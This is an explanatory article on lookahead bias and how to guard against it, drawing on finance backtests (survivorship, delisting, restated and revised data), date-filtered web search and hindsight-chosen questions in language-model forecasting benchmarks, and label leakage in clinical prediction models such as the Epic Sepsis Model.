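# Lookahead bias in finance and medicine, and what its safeguards offer the evaluation of language models

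## What is lookahead bias, and how can it reach a language model's score?

Lookahead bias is the error that arises when a test on past data uses information nobody had at the time being simulated. Quantitative finance, where analysts test investment rules on old prices, and clinical medicine, where researchers build risk scores from old patient records, have long dealt with it. Their safeguards include archives that keep data as they stood on each date, repeated refitting on past data alone, gaps between the training and test periods, discounting results for the number of attempts, and publishing study plans before any outcome exists. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise a related problem because developers train them on enormous collections of text that may already report the outcomes a tester later asks them to predict.

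### A profit that nobody could have earned

In an invented example of lookahead bias, companies A and B both trade at $100 a share on 31 December. A's earnings rose during the year and B's fell, but neither company publishes its annual accounts until 15 March, when A's shares rise to $110 and B's drop to $90. Some years later, an analyst writes a program to test whether buying companies with rising earnings is profitable. The analyst's database files annual earnings under the last day of the financial year, so the program looks up 31 December, finds A's higher earnings, and simulates buying A at $100 and selling at $110 in March.

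The simulated return, the gain divided by the price paid, is 10%. No investor following the rule could have earned it, because on 31 December outsiders did not yet know which company had done better. A coin toss between A and B would have returned nothing on average, and an investor who waited for the accounts would have paid $110 for A. The entire simulated profit arises because the database dates the accounts two and a half months before they were published.

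The analyst has run a backtest, which tests a strategy or model on past data as if the outcomes were still unknown. The simulated decision may use only information available by the as-of date, which here is 31 December. The March accounts were not yet available then, so the decision may not use them.

Analysts rarely judge a strategy by return alone, since a steady 10% a year is worth more than a 50% gain followed by a 30% loss. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate (roughly what short-term government debt pays) divided by the standard deviation of the returns. Suppose the flawed backtest shows returns of 8%, 10% and 12% over three years, with a risk-free rate of 2%. The average excess return is 8 percentage points and the standard deviation is 2, so the Sharpe ratio is 4. The US stock market's ratio was about 0.5 between 1976 and 2017. Seeing the accounts early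 inflates the ratio because it raises the average return and, by helping the strategy avoid bad years, lowers the standard deviation.

The mistake is a standard one, and *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (Daniel, Sornette and Wohrmann, 2008) uses it to illustrate the definition of the bias. Publication delays also vary, which makes them easy to underestimate. Siemens closed its 2012 financial year on 30 September, released preliminary results on 8 November and published the audited report on 28 November, according to S&P Capital IQ's *Point-In-Time vs. Lagged Fundamentals* (2015). *The Cross-Section of Expected Stock Returns* (Fama and French, 1992) reports that American companies then had 90 days to file annual reports with the stock-market regulator, and that on average 19.8% missed the deadline. Among companies with a December year end that met it, more than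 40% filed on 31 March, and those reports did not become public until April.

Earlier studies had often allowed three months, which would still have let in some unpublished figures. Fama and French allowed at least six, matching accounts for financial years that ended in one calendar year with returns from July of the next year onward. With a gap this long, the test ignores figures that companies that reported early had already published. The gap also doesn't keep out changes that a company makes when it restates its accounts years later. An analyst needs point-in-time data to exclude those, because such data contain only what existed on a given date.

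### How a language model is made, and where its data stop

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it, using a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model better predicts a huge body of text, including web pages, newspapers and Wikipedia. The developer then trains the model further on smaller and more selective material, such as example conversations and people's ratings of answers, before freezing the weights and releasing the model.

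From then on the model computes each answer from the user's input and the fixed weights. As Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, the training text still influences the answers through those weights. That text often includes both an event and what happened next. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a loan announcement. The training data may include both the original news and a later article on the jump in the share price, and the model learns to associate the two.

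The training cutoff is the date at which the developer says the training data stop. Developers publish it to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, caution testers against treating it as a guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. The cutoff may cover only pretraining, while the user ratings used in a later training stage come from after that date. Some developers state no cutoff at all. The release date is a firmer limit, because most developers don't change the weights of a version after releasing it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses the cutoff as a criterion for selecting models, but does not treat it as proof that the later training stages contained nothing newer.

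Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The ideal forecasting benchmark would ask a model about future events and wait for the outcomes. That can take months or years, which is too long for comparing new releases quickly. So researchers backtest. They pick a past as-of date, try to restrict the model to what people knew then, and ask it about events that have happened since.

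### Inputs, choices and weights

Temporal leakage occurs when information from after the as-of date reaches a forecast. In a backtest, this information can enter through the inputs, through a choice someone made with hindsight, or through the model's weights.

The company accounts were a leak through the inputs, which Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call feature leakage. With language models, this leakage often comes from web search. Testers limit the results to pages dated before the as-of date, but site owners update pages without changing the date, and an old article may appear beside a new sidebar or new comments. The ranking of results can also leak later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and found articles on US politics near the top, including one on how the Electoral College works.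 The association between that date and US politics became strong only after the events of 6 January 2021. A developer's standing instructions to the model are another input that can leak information. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

Using hindsight to choose what to test can bias a backtest even when every figure in it is correct and correctly dated. Daniel and colleagues compared two portfolios, each invested equally in the 500 companies of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, and held unchanged from January 2001 to December 2006. The portfolio based on the index's membership at the start of the period returned 2.3% a year, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.1, while the one based on membership at the end returned 6.4% a year, with a ratio of 0.4 (neither ratio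 subtracts the risk-free rate). A company whose shares had crashed would probably have dropped out of the index by the end, so the second portfolio excluded many of the losers from the start. Daniel and colleagues add that most standard databases did not record changes in index membership, which made the current list the natural one to use.

Question sets for language models have the same weakness. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, which a researcher in 2025 picks for a backtest because its answer has become known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows the test is taking place in 2025 can rule out "yes" without knowing anything about her health. In a set that Halawi and colleagues assembled in 2024, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting. The remedy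 is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test, though this leaves fewer questions. Writing questions afterwards from news reports also distorts the set, because newspapers seldom report what did not happen. In one news-based set, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

Picking a strategy after seeing the results is also a form of lookahead bias. An analyst who tests a hundred trading rules on the same ten years of data and reports the best one has used the outcomes of those years to choose it. Every variant scored counts as a trial, even if it goes unreported, and so does every reworded prompt tested on a language model.

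A model's weights can carry later information even when the questions and inputs contain none. Chen and colleagues describe a forecast for January 2010 that uses returns only through December 2009 but comes from a model trained on data through 2015. Such a backtest has two dates to check, one for the inputs and one for the training data. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave the language model Llama 2 the text of a September 2019 earnings call by Zoom, the video-call company, and asked for the firm's risks in 2020. The answer mentioned the "COVID-19 pandemic", a phrase that did not exist when the call took place. More subtly, they note, if a developer trains only on news about companies that survived to some later date, the selection itself can reveal later information, even if every article predates the forecast.

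Finance already had standard corrections for lookahead bias that enters through inputs and choices. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) cites those for late data, for companies that vanish from the records and for strategies picked from many attempts, but finds only limited work on the bias that language models introduce, which it calls "parametric look-ahead bias". Sarkar and Vafa also call it a new form. Ordinary regressions can have the same bias. One fitted on returns through 2015 and applied to January 2010 leaks later information through its coefficients, so a careful analyst refits it on data through 2009. The new difficulty with a language model is that someone else did the fitting, on text the tester usually cannot inspect, and few testers could afford to repeat it.

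A leak through the weights need not raise the score. Chen and colleagues tested models that forecast stock returns from past returns, training a separate version for each year-end cutoff. In 18 of 20 comparisons for the US market, versions trained on one to three extra years of data from after the forecast date had larger average squared errors than the version whose data ended before it. These were numerical models trained on noisy return series, so the result is weak evidence about a language model whose training text states the outcome in plain words. But it does mean a tester who finds a breach of the as-of date still has to measure its effect on the score.

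### Lookahead bias and contamination

A test is contaminated when a model's training data contains the test questions, their answers, or text that reveals the answers. Contamination depends on whether somebody published the answer before training ended, while lookahead bias depends on whether the outcome came after the as-of date. A test can have either fault or both.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, use the example question of whether a country will enter a recession by the fourth quarter of 2023. Suppose the as-of date is 1 January 2023. If the model's training cutoff is in mid-2024, its training data may include reports of the answer. If so, the data are contaminated, and a forecast that draws on those reports also has lookahead bias, because the answer did not yet exist on the as-of date. A model with a cutoff in December 2022 was not trained on such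 reports, but if its search tool returns an article from 2024, the forecast has lookahead bias without contamination.

Contamination can occur without lookahead bias. Suppose a mathematics competition in 2022 asked for the remainder when 7<sup>100</sup> is divided by 5, and posted the solution, 1, online. A model trained on text through 2024 may reproduce the answer without working it out, which is contamination. There is no lookahead bias, because a solver on any date could have calculated the answer. Safeguards built around as-of dates are therefore less useful for such problems.

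Searching the training data for a forecasting question's wording can also miss contamination. Zhang and Stadie explain that the later events that decide the outcome also shape what people write in the following months, so text from those months carries information about the outcome even if it never contains the question. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 statement by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. A model trained on commentary from 2021 and 2022 can recall that inflation rose instead of inferring from the statement that it will.

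### How a leak changes the score

Medical studies often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* expresses the AUROC as a count of correctly ordered pairs. Suppose two patients are readmitted to hospital, with predicted risks of 0.8 and 0.4, and three are not, with risks of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each readmitted patient with each of the others gives six pairs. The model orders five correctly and gets only the pair with risks of 0.4 and 0.5 wrong, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If a note written after the readmission were accidentally included in the inputs and raised the 0.4 to 0.6, the AUROC would rise to 1, the maximum.

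The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Halving all five would leave it unchanged, however poorly the halved risks matched the true frequency of readmission.

The Brier score depends on the size of the probabilities. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of recession scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the recession comes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 either way.

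Because the score squares the forecast's error, a partial leak can produce much of the improvement of a complete one. Suppose a model without later information would put the chance of a recession at 30%, and the recession comes. Its score would be 0.49. If traces of later reporting move the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, the score falls to about 0.12, a drop three quarters as large as full knowledge of the outcome would bring. In Zhang and Stadie's general formula, which assumes that leaked information always moves a forecast toward the outcome, moving it a fraction w of the way lowers the score by a share w(2 − w) of its leak-free value. The improvement is greatest on outcomes that surprised people and that the training text covered well, and it nearly disappears on easy questions.

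A model can also get a better Brier score on events from shortly before the cutoff without leakage. Training data cover recent periods more densely, so the model may legitimately have learned more background on them. Zhang and Stadie call this recency, and it can be indistinguishable from leakage in a table of scores.

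## Can historical data be frozen as it stood on the day?

Researchers can recover much of what investors and economists knew on a past date because a few institutions kept the old figures when new ones replaced them. Nobody kept such a record for most of the web, where language models look for evidence. People in finance built their archives only after decades of testing strategies on databases whose owners had dropped, added or overwritten records. Researchers found many of these distortions by comparing a database with a source closer to the original.

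### Funds and companies that disappear

Survivorship bias comes from testing only on companies or funds that lasted until somebody compiled the data. Morningstar's OnDisc, a commercial database of mutual funds, reported returns back to January 1976, but only for funds that still existed at the end. In *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002) pieced together monthly returns from 1962 to 1995 for all known diversified US share funds, including those that had since disappeared. Of the 2,071 funds, 1,346 were still operating at the end, and the other 725 had trailed them by about 4% a year.

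They then compared average returns with and without the dead funds. Leaving them out raised the average by 0.07% a year in one-year samples and by about 1% a year in samples longer than 15 years. Over 15 years, $100 grows to $317 at 8% a year and to $276 at 7%. The bias grows with sample length because funds tend to close after several poor years rather than one. A fund that did badly in 1994 was often still open at the end of 1995, so its bad year stayed in the average, but a fund that did badly in 1984 had had time to close and drop out. The true bias may be larger, since Carhart and colleagues found no returns for 53 of the dead funds.

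Even a database sold as complete can have this fault. The Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP), which supplies the standard data on American share prices, also sold a "Survivor Bias Free" database of mutual funds. *A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 2001) found that the database listed every fund but had no returns for many of them. Those funds differed from the rest, so the average return was too high, as it would be in a list of survivors.

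Survivorship can also change which strategies appear to work. In *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, Brown and colleagues (1992) used numerical examples to show that a sample of surviving funds can falsely suggest that good past returns predict good later ones. Funds that take large risks either fail and leave the sample or do well, so the risky funds that remain show high returns period after period. In actual fund records, though, Carhart and colleagues found that leaving out dead funds weakened the link between past and later returns. The direction of the bias depends on how funds come to close, so an analyst can't correct such a test by subtracting a standard percentage.

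The return missing from data on individual shares is often the last one. When a company goes bankrupt, the stock exchange delists it, or stops trading its shares, and the final loss comes after the last price on the exchange. *The Delisting Bias in CRSP Data* (Shumway, 1997) found that correct final returns were unavailable for most shares delisted since 1962 for bankruptcy and other negative reasons. Shumway used prices from trading outside the exchanges to show that the omitted returns were large.

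*The Delisting Bias in CRSP's Nasdaq Data* (Shumway and Warther, 1999) estimated that filling each such gap on the Nasdaq exchange with a return of −55% would correct the bias. If 95 of 100 small companies return 10% and the other five fail, a database that leaves out the five shows an average return of 10%. Counting each of the five at −55% lowers the average to 6.75%. Earlier researchers had reported that small companies on Nasdaq earned higher returns than large ones. After the correction, Shumway and Warther found no evidence that this had ever been true.

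The correction can raise a strategy's return as well as lower it. Many strategies buy the companies at one end of a ranking and bet against those at the other. *Delisting returns and their effect on accounting-based market anomalies* (Beaver, McNichols and Price, 2007) found that delisted companies tend to cluster in the lowest tenth on several common measures. A strategy that bets against companies with low earnings profits when they collapse, so including the delistings raises its return. A strategy that buys companies with low accruals (the part of earnings not yet received in cash) owns more of the companies that failed, so including them lowers its return.

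### Records added or changed later

When database owners add a company or fund, they often add its past figures too, a practice known as backfill. They are more likely to add those that have already succeeded, so the backfilled records come mostly from successful companies and funds. Nobody using the database in the years those records cover would have found them there.

Banz and Breen (1986), in *Sample-Dependent Results Using Accounting and Market Data*, compared two databases of company accounts. One was the widely used Compustat, in its standard version. The other contained no figures from after the simulated date and no companies selected with hindsight. Banz and Breen formed share portfolios from the accounts in each. The returns differed significantly, and the two databases led to different conclusions about the same hypothesis.

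Companies also change their own past accounts. The energy company Enron drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and Paleka and colleagues note that many databases no longer report the original values. A backtest set in 1999 that uses the revised figures could avoid Enron's shares because of information that investors did not have. Data suppliers alter accounts too, when they fit them into a common format. *Revisiting Accounting Based Return Anomalies* documents significant discrepancies between the values companies filed for several items and the values in Compustat. Suppliers could also take days or even weeks to process a filing, so a backtest that treats data as available from the filing date may still use it before investors who relied on the processed version had it.

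CRSP has changed even past share returns, which seem less open to revision. In January 2025 it stopped updating the version of its stock file behind many published papers. The newer version assumes that investors reinvest a dividend on the first day the shares trade without it, instead of at the end of that month. Schwarz, Walter and Weiss (2026), in *Rewriting CRSP's History*, found that this and some smaller changes altered 9.62% of past monthly returns by more than 0.01 percentage points. The altered returns moved by 0.22 points on average. Most findings survive, because the differences tend to cancel out over decades. Across 68 ways of sorting shares, each in thousands of variants, only about 0.5% of the average return differences gained or lost statistical significance. But Schwarz and colleagues found no article that specified which version it used. They also cite studies that found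 altered historical records in databases of analysts' forecasts, hedge funds, executive pay and companies' environmental and social ratings.

### Storing the date on which each figure became known

Governments publish a first estimate of economic output before all the records have arrived, then revise it for years as tax returns and census data come in. They also change definitions every few years. *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* (Croushore and Stark, 2000) traced the official US economic growth rate for a single quarter, the first of 1977.

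| Date of the published data | Annualized growth, first quarter of 1977 |
|---|---|
| May 1977 | 5.2% |
| August 1977 | 7.5% |
| August 1978 | 7.3% |
| August 1979 | 8.9% |
| Late 1980 | 9.6% |
| August 1982 | 8.9% |
| February 1986 | 5.6% |
| Late 1991 | 6.0% |
| February 1996 | 5.3% |
| May 1997 | 4.9% |
| Early 2000 | 5.0% |

A point-in-time database never overwrites an old value with a new one, and it gives each value two dates, one for the period it describes and one for the day it became known. A query as of 1 January 1979 returns the latest value known by then, 7.3%, whereas an ordinary database queried in 2000 would have given 5.0%. For company accounts, the second date is that of the filing or press release, according to S&P Capital IQ. Index membership lists can work the same way. When a company leaves an index, the database keeps its record and adds a leaving date, so the company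 still appears in test sets for earlier dates.

Croushore and Stark, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, had to build their archive from old printed publications. It contains a snapshot, which they call a vintage, for the middle of every quarter from November 1965 onward. The publications didn't always state when a revised figure had come out, so when in doubt, they left a figure out until they were sure the public had it. A simulated forecaster may therefore know slightly less than a real one did, which is the safer error in a backtest. Collecting the data took about eight years and many student assistants.

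The size of the revisions does not determine how much they distort a test. Business investment grew by 5.7% a year in the first half of the 1990s according to the 1995 data, but by 2.7% according to the 1999 data. Yet Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, found that revisions hardly affected the accuracy of their forecasts of total output. Their simple model predicted growth from its values in the previous four quarters. Each quarter they refitted it and forecast the next year's growth, once with the data available at the time and once with the revised data of August 1999. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 2.38 percentage points with the original data and 2.40 with the revised data.

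Individual forecasts could still differ a lot, as they did in 1976. Croushore and Stark suspect that the result won't hold for other kinds of models. They cite Diebold and Rudebusch, who found that an index of leading indicators predicted industrial production much worse with the data available at the time than with revised data.

### Why a date filter does not freeze the web

Unlike a query to a point-in-time database, a web search with a date filter can return information from after the cutoff, because a web page usually has a single date and no record of its earlier versions. Paleka and colleagues searched for "Nihon Hidankyo", a Japanese organization, among pages dated January to September 2024. One result was dated 14 January but highlighted the organization's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

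Search rankings are harder to check. Besides "jan 6", which returned early articles on US politics, Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018. Wuhan is a very large Chinese city, but the results prominently featured its Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "October 7" among pages from before 2022 returned pages about conflict in the Middle East. A search for "June 18", the date of the Battle of Waterloo, returned ordinary pages about the date. The contrast suggests that later events shaped the ranking. Paleka and colleagues present this as a strong hypothesis, since a tester can't rerun Google's 2018 ranking to compare.

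These examples were chosen by hand. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how common the problem is. They took 393 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus and had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They ran the queries on Google and DuckDuckGo, with the date filter set to the day each question opened, and collected roughly 100 pages per question from each engine. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then graded every page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (gives the answer).

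On Google, 71% of the questions had at least one page with a major clue (grade 3 or 4), and 41% had a page that gave the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the shares were 81% and 55%. About a third of all pages contained something from after the as-of date. On Google, that share was 46% for questions opened in 2021 and 27% for those opened in 2025, probably because site owners had less time to change the newer pages. People who graded 134 of the pages agreed with the model's grades on 76% of them, and most disagreements were between neighboring grades.

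One question from November 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a missile database first published in 2017, but its owners had since added launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text contained no later information, but a list of related articles on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023. For a question about new NATO members, a page marked as last updated in 2020 reported that Finland had joined in 2023. A program that double-checks the date on the page would have let it through. A page can also reveal the answer by what it omits. For an October 2021 question about whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search found a CNN timeline of the conflict through 2025 with no war in it.

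El Lahib and colleagues then tested how much such pages help a forecaster. They used 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after gpt-oss-120b's training cutoff, each with at least one page that contained the answer. The model's average Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with only the clean pages, and 0.108 with only the pages graded 3 or 4. The last figure probably overstates the effect on an ordinary backtest, because every question had a page with the answer and the model saw the leaky pages without the 70 or so clean ones around them. The same model also graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread a page the same way twice. Still, the clean pages barely helped, so if search had improved the score on these questions, nearly all of the improvement would have come from the leak.

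Leaked pages also affect the reasons models give for their forecasts. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split those reasons into single claims and looked up when each became public. They estimated each claim's influence by rerunning the model with different subsets of the claims. On 827 questions that resolved after the training cutoffs of all three models tested, later information accounted for at most 0.6% of the total influence without search and 16.7% to 18.5% with a date-filtered search. If the stated cutoffs are right, the models could not have remembered these outcomes, so the leaks came from the search results.

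### Better filters, saved pages and older search methods

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes a system that adds three checks to the search engine's date filter. A language model discards results that contain later information, the system's other tools return only data from before the as-of date, and a block list excludes websites where the answer appears. Zhang and colleagues also check the model's own claims and base the final forecast only on those that pass. On the 827 questions, this cut the share of later information to between 2.7% and 4.2%. On a separate set of 1,942 older questions, the Brier score was at most 0.015 worse than with date-filtered search alone, presumably in part because the forecasts benefited less from leaks.

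Paleka and colleagues point out that filters can introduce their own error. Suppose a newspaper reports in March that a merger will probably fail, then updates the same page in June to report that the merger went through. A good filter discards the page, but this also removes the March version, which would have misled a forecaster at the time. The simulated forecaster therefore does better than a real one would have.

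A copy of the page from March would avoid both errors. The forecasting company FutureSearch saved web pages before its test questions resolved, and its search tool returns only those pages. According to El Lahib and colleagues, the tool still uses Google's current ranking to order them, which FutureSearch acknowledges could cause bias. Someone also has to save the pages in time, or hope that a general archive such as the Wayback Machine has a copy from the right week. El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen snapshots but did not test how much leakage these would remove.

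Other researchers restrict the search to one closed collection. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays questions from the prediction market Polymarket and lets the model read only posts from before the as-of date in a frozen copy of public Reddit. It compares the model's forecast with the outcome and with the market price on that date, which reflects what traders knew then. Because the copy never changes, another team can repeat the test on the same evidence. However, Reddit users can edit old posts, so a post is certain to contain nothing written after the as-of date only if somebody copied it by that date. A system's score with Reddit alone may also be a poor guide to how it would do with newspapers and official statistics.

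*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) takes a stricter approach and gives its forecasters no access to news or the open web, because site owners keep editing pages and search providers insert live information that date filters miss. An investor following a merger would read the news, so the test measures forecasters who have less information than real ones. Paleka and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, limiting search to Wikipedia and to news sources with clear and reliable dates. Wikipedia is unusually close to a point-in-time database because it stores past versions of its articles with the time of each edit.

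Ranking is still biased in all of these collections if a modern search engine orders the results. Paleka and colleagues propose using simpler or older methods. One is TF-IDF, a formula that ranks a document by how often it contains the query's words, giving rare words more weight. Another is an older embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers to match them by meaning. A model trained before the as-of date can't associate Wuhan with the pandemic. Point-in-time language models apply the same idea to the forecaster itself. These search methods may return much worse results, and tests would then underestimate how well a system would forecast today with a modern search engine.

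### Questions that reveal their own answers

A tester who froze every page perfectly could still leak the answer by choosing the question with hindsight. Suppose that in 2021, when Queen Elizabeth was 95, a forecaster put the chance that she would live to be 100 at 40%. She died in September 2022, so the forecast has a Brier score of (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16. A model that knows the test takes place in 2025 can rule out a "yes", which nobody could confirm before her hundredth birthday in April 2026, and get a perfect score of 0. In a test run today, the question doesn't leak the answer, because that birthday has passed and a researcher could have confirmed either answer.

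The leak can also reveal that the answer is "yes". A question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036 can resolve to "yes" at any time, but to "no" only when 2036 arrives. Paleka and colleagues found this question in the set by Halawi and colleagues, who selected questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, so its presence there implies that the war had begun. Questions with this flaw made up at least 3.8% of that set and at least 10% of a set that Tao and colleagues published in 2025.

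Shares of this size do limited damage. If a model would otherwise average a Brier score of 0.2 on the affected questions and the leak lowers that to 0, its average over the whole set improves by about 0.008 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. That could still reverse the order of two closely matched models. To benefit from the leak, the model must also infer that it is in a backtest, and Paleka and colleagues have no proof that such flaws raised any published score.

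Questions written afterwards from news reports can give away much more. One was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the question itself suggests that it happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the questions in that set are too specific in this way, though they call the judgment subjective.

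They also measured how much a question's wording reveals about its answer. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the earlier questions in the set and tested it on later ones without giving it any news. It answered up to 80% of the four-option questions correctly, where guessing would get 25%. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, which people write before the outcome is known, it got only 55% and 59% right, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Some researchers add versions of their news-based questions altered to have the opposite answer, but Paleka and colleagues found these were still too specific.

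Question sets built from news can also have survivorship bias. If a company shuts down early in 2025, newspapers soon stop writing about it, so a program that generates questions from their articles is unlikely to produce one about its third-quarter revenue. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have been asked that question, and the right answer would have been $0.

The equivalent of an index's original membership list is the full list of questions that people had posed by the as-of date. Once a tester removes the questions whose deadlines have not yet passed, no long-range questions remain. For example, a backtest run in December 2026 with an as-of date of January 2025 can't include any question with a deadline more than two years after the as-of date.

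## What did medicine learn from predictors recorded too late?

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's risk from the hospital record as it stands at one moment, such as 24 hours after admission. That moment is time zero, medicine's equivalent of the as-of date. If a test on old records includes entries that staff made after time zero, those entries may reveal the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Medical researchers call this label leakage, because "label" is the machine learning term for the outcome.

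### Why a timestamp can mislead

Hospital staff often make an entry in a patient's record after the time it refers to. In an invented example, a patient arrives at 8 a.m. on a Monday, and time zero is 2 p.m. that day.

| Entry | Time it refers to | Time it entered the record |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, from an earlier stay | Two years before | Two years before |
| Heart rate | Monday, 1:40 p.m. | Monday, 1:45 p.m. |
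| Doctor's note on the morning examination | Monday, 9 a.m. | Monday, 5:30 p.m. |
| Result of a blood test | Monday, 11 a.m. (when the nurse drew the blood) | Wednesday, 10 a.m. |
| Billing code for septic shock | Monday (date of admission) | Two weeks later |

A researcher who filters on the middle column keeps all five entries, although the record held only the first two at 2 p.m.

American hospitals attach a "present on admission" flag to diagnoses that the patient already had on arrival. The flag doesn't show that anyone knew about the condition at that time, so these diagnoses are less safe to use than they look. As Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, official guidance tells staff to add the flag after they have assigned the diagnostic codes.

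### Predicting death from billing codes

The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and hospitals use them for billing. Staff can revise them during a stay and finalize them only after discharge. Ramadan and colleagues describe a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, develops septic shock, and dies several days later after a cardiac arrest. On the first day, only the pain could have been available to a model, but the finished record lists all of these diagnoses under the same admission.

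Ramadan and colleagues tested how well the finished codes alone predict death in the hospital. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. The data covered 180,640 patients and 422,534 admissions, about 2% of which ended in death. They trained three common types of model on the codes, without vital signs, laboratory results or medications. The AUROCs were 0.971, 0.973 and 0.976, which means the best model gave a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived in 97.6% of such pairs. Published models trained on the same data had done worse with many more kinds of input.

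The strongest predictors explain why. In the logistic regression, which gives each code a separate weight, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, one for brain death by 113, and one for palliative care by 98. The other two models relied heavily on "do not resuscitate" status. One of them also used a code for superficial injury to the cornea, which ranked 17th in importance. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that staff record such minor complaints when a patient is stable enough for staff to attend to them. Deleting the codes obviously linked to death would therefore not have removed the leak.

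Splitting the data by date did not remove late-recorded predictors either. Ramadan and colleagues trained on one set of admissions, tested on another from a different period, and excluded from the test set anyone who also appeared in the training set. But every admission in both sets still came with codes that were finalized when it ended.

Ramadan and colleagues then checked how often other researchers had used such codes. From a search sorted by citations per year, they took the first 100 studies that built prediction models on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, MIMIC-III. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome within the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used that admission's ICD codes as inputs. The documentation of both databases warns against this. They did not rerun the 37 models, so they can't tell how much the codes inflated each result. A model that combines a few codes with many laboratory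 values might perform almost as well without the codes. They suspect that the error is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, where outsiders can't check for it, but they have no evidence for that.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

A treatment order can leak the outcome even when its timestamp is right. The best-known case concerns sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of more than half of American patients, developed a model to warn staff in time. The model computes a risk score from each patient's record every 20 minutes. According to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic built it on data from 405,000 patient encounters and reported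 an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in internal documents.

The first independent validation of the model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), found an AUC of 0.63. It examined 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's medical center, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations. Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

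Karandeep Singh, one of Wong's co-authors, blamed how Epic defined its target. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognize sepsis. Wong and colleagues instead used clinical criteria close to those of the US health authorities.

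But doctors often act before a patient meets such criteria. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospitalizations at the same medical center to find when staff first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for microbes in the blood) or a lactate measurement (another blood test used in suspected sepsis). In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. The researchers then scored the model three times on the same hospitalizations, each time counting fewer of its predictions.

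| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The model looked best when it was least useful, after the doctors already knew.

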